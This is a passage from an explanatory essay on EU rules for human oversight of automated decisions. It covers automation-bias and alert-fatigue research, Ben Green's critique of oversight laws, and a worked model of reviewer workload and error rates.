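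The rewrite now looks unlikely to survive in that form. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reports that the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to drop the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), lists changes on research, data breaches and sensitive data but none on automated decisions. In Parliament, a joint draft report from two committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations between the two institutions could not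 start until Parliament adopted its position, which it had not done by late November. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### What providers and deployers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own system can be both.

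| Provision | Who owes the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 14 | Provider | The design must let people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | The people assigned to oversight must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
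| Article 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision harms can get a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers most of the standalone high-risk uses that the Act lists, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no other EU law already gives the person that right.

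The Act's strictest oversight rules cover systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify them. Article 12 does not expressly require other high-risk systems to record who reviewed a result.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Omnibus, which moved faster than the part on data protection, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on 16 June, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June as the date of adoption. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and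 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three, so its effective date is less clear. It has no practical effect, however, until the law classifies a system as high-risk.

### What neither law requires

Neither law requires a checker to stay within a decidable fragment, return "unknown" or record the provenance of each norm. A system that always answers yes or no could probably satisfy Articles 12 and 14 if it logged its answers and let a trained operator override them, though it would also have to meet the Act's separate requirements on accuracy and risk management.

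The GDPR comes closer to demanding a third verdict when facts are missing, because it requires personal data to be accurate. A department that recorded an estimate as someone's actual income, as in Robodebt, would struggle to defend the record as accurate. But the department could comply by finding the payslip or dropping the claim, and its software would still have only two verdicts.

Some checkers may fall outside the AI Act. Its preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules "defined solely by natural persons", but it also counts systems that infer from encoded knowledge as AI, so the status of a logic program such as s(LAW) is debatable. Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between hand-written rules and neural networks, since both are automated processing.

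A right to an explanation is also of limited use to someone who wants to contest a decision. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out that an explanation of how a system reached its result does not show whether the system obeyed the rules. The person has to compare the explanation with the law and may need a lawyer. They propose that each automated system come with a formal list of the norms it must satisfy. When someone contests a decision, a program or a person would check it against the list. This requires a record of the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time and the version of the system that made the decision.

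Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, partly because the price range for each class of ticket was comparable to earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn "comparable" into a rule that the range may not differ by more than 30 per cent from the average for the same route and day over five years. If the airline chose that number alone, it would be over-claiming. They therefore recommend getting the regulator's approval beforehand, so that someone with authority has settled what "comparable" means.

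To save computing costs, they suggest checking only contested decisions. That suits an airline with a watchful regulator, but it would miss errors when the people affected have no reason to suspect one. A norm checker that runs on every case could find those errors too.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Article 14 names it and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

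In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid missed six events that the gauges showed clearly. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

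Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professionals make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
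|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second kind wrong. A reviewer with this weakness is least useful when the machine errs.

People may defer to a program no more than they would to another person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including civil servants. The participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. If the same is true of senior officials, they would be no more critical of a junior colleague's recommendation than of a program's.

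The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. For a time, the fault produced wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had no warning of the fault, but they could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records, which probably explains much of the difference from the flight simulator. However, the faults were not assigned at random, and one office may not be typical.

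Teaching reviewers about automation bias helps only partly. In another flight simulation, which Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people trained about it followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. This is some reason to doubt the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, though the rule requires two people to confirm a match separately, whereas a crew works together.

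### Overridden alerts and approved requests

Automation bias makes people accept too much of what a system tells them, but frequent alerts can have the opposite effect. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unusual dose. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers on such warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them.

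Many overrides are appropriate. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6 per cent of them, and reviewers who assessed a sample of the overrides judged 53 per cent appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 92 per cent for allergy warnings to 12 per cent for warnings about patients' kidney function. The override rate alone would not show a hospital where the software wastes doctors' time and where doctors are ignoring something important.

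Repeated alerts seem to do more harm than a heavy workload. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and less likely still as more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no effect of workload alone, and no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new alert. This is another reason to design a norm checker to store answers and reuse them.

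Users of AI agents face a similar stream of requests. In a 2026 engineering post, *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. One cannot tell whether that is too high without knowing how many requests were harmful. If 99 in 100 are harmless, a careful user would approve more than 93 per cent. The figure does show that the company can infer very little from an approval about whether anyone considered the action. Anthropic also used the figure to argue for having a classifier make many of these decisions, which makes its product more convenient.

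Many users stop approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the same agent let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to supervising the whole. That approach may be right for code, which a user can usually restore, but it would be a poor model for payments, which are harder to reverse.

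The design of a request matters as well. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70.2 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate in Chrome and 33 per cent in Firefox. The browsers have different users and the warnings differed in several ways, so these figures don't show what caused the gap. But in both browsers, users clicked through no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, so they don't ignore every interruption.

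### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, thinks that laws on human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be meaningful.

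He begins with evidence that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. They defer to wrong outputs and override right ones, and explanations don't reliably help. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because an official will make the final decision, even though that official is unlikely to catch the flaws. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency's leaders and the vendor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

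Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. It could use the system only after that justification had been open to public review and approved through a democratic process.

One reply is that Green underrates reviewers. Allegheny County's staff caught errors without special training in automation bias, which counts against assuming that oversight always fails. Green can accept this result, because he proposes asking agencies for this kind of evidence.

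Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also give reasons, take responsibility, slow a process down, or treat the people affected with respect. A benefits claimant may reasonably want a human to hear her case even if the human is no more accurate than the program. Crootof and her colleagues agree with Green that lawmakers often add a person without saying what the person is for, and they want the law to specify the role and equip people for it. This seems a fair amendment to Green's view, but the other roles can also become excuses. Green was worried about reviewers whose real function is to take responsibility for decisions they cannot change.

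His critique is weaker against systems that refer questions of judgement to a person. In the mammogram experiment and in most of the policies he surveyed, the machine supplies an answer and the person can accept or reject it. When a checker refers the question "Is this disclosure wider than is reasonable?", the person has to answer it without a suggestion from the machine. The law often gives that decision to a person anyway, and an agency cannot replace a minister's discretion with a better-tested algorithm. But there is little direct evidence that people answer open questions well when they have many to answer, and a tired official can write "reasonable" without thinking, just as she can click "approve" without thinking.

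Green's point about legitimacy fully applies to these designs. For example, a vendor could advertise that its checker "refers hard cases to experts" even if the buyer has hired only two experts for 10,000 cases a week.

### How escalating more can raise the error rate

Two formulas show how many reviewers are enough. If a system receives N cases a day, escalates a share e of them, and each takes a reviewer t minutes, then

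daily review hours = N × e × t ÷ 60

If C is the checker's error rate on the cases it keeps, and R is the reviewers' error rate on the rest, then

total error = (1 − e) × C + e × R

C and R both depend on e, so escalating more does not always help, even if reviewers are more accurate than the checker. A sensible checker escalates its least certain cases first, so C falls as e rises. R rises if the same number of people have to work faster. In a small study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), five radiologists reported on CT scans at their normal pace and at twice that pace. They missed something major in 6 of 60 cases at the normal pace and in 16 of 60 at the faster one.

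A hypothetical agency receives 2,000 applications a day and has ten reviewers, each of whom can spend five hours a day on referred cases. At first the checker refers 10 per cent, or 200 cases. At 15 minutes each, they take 50 hours, which is all the time the reviewers have. After a complaint about a wrong automatic decision, the agency raises the share to 30 per cent, or 600 cases. It now needs 150 hours of review a day, and so 30 reviewers. If it hires nobody, the reviewers have five minutes for each case.

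| | 10% escalated, 10 reviewers | 30% escalated, 10 reviewers | 30% escalated, 30 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each referred case | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Checker's errors | 5% of 1,800 = 90 | 2% of 1,400 = 28 | 2% of 1,400 = 28 |
| Reviewers' errors | 5% of 200 = 10 | 15% of 600 = 90 | 5% of 600 = 30 |
| **Total errors** | **100 (5.0%)** | **118 (5.9%)** | **58 (2.9%)** |

The change prevents 42 errors a day if there are enough reviewers and adds 18 if there are not. The people harmed are the 200 whose cases already went to a reviewer, among whom errors rise from 10 to 30. In the 400 newly referred cases, the hurried reviewers make 60 errors, barely fewer than the 62 the checker would have made. Escalating 30 per cent of cases reduces total errors only if the reviewers' error rate stays below 12 per cent. At that rate, they make 72 errors in 600 cases, which together with the checker's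 remaining 28 equals the original 100.

If the reviewers refused to hurry, a queue would grow by 400 cases a day and reach 8,000 after 20 working days. Most applicants in it would in effect be subject to whatever the system does while a case waits for review.

If a checker escalates nearly everything, as Amazon's low recall would require, the overall result depends almost entirely on its reviewers. Reviewers can also make a good system worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI alone was better. This supports escalating by type of question, because a reviewer who adds nothing to a date calculation may help a great deal in deciding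 what "reasonable" means.

The total also counts every error equally. Wrongly refusing someone's rent support usually does more harm than granting a small overpayment, so an agency should calculate the two kinds of error separately. For judgement terms, it first has to define what counts as an error, for example a decision that an appeal body would overturn.

Few organisations know their own R. One way to measure it, used in airport security, is to insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. An agency could likewise add settled cases to its reviewers' queue, including some where the checker's suggestion is wrong, and track the results as the workload changes.

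### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers do better work if they get the open question instead of a finished verdict. A bank's reviewer might read: "A fraud investigator has asked for three months of this customer's transactions. Would sending twelve months be wider than is reasonable?" The system can hold back any suggestion until the reviewer has answered. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation at once. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that chose its screens by staff satisfaction might reject the ones that work best.

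The reviewer also needs the text of the norm, its source and its version. Otherwise, she may apply the programmer's paraphrase or a rule that Parliament has since amended. She should see the relevant facts, where each came from, and which are estimates. If she thinks the encoded rule misstates the law, she needs somewhere to report it.

Neither European law sets a minimum time for human review, so staffing plans need to allow for it. Article 26 of the AI Act mentions "necessary support", which a regulator could read as including enough hours but a deployer may read as requiring only a training course.

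Finally, the reviewer needs the power to decide, which Robodebt's officers lacked. Article 26 requires deployers to give her authority. In practice, that means she can reverse the checker's decision without her manager's permission, ask for a missing document, or leave the case undecided. It also means that if her targets reward closed files, these choices don't count against her.
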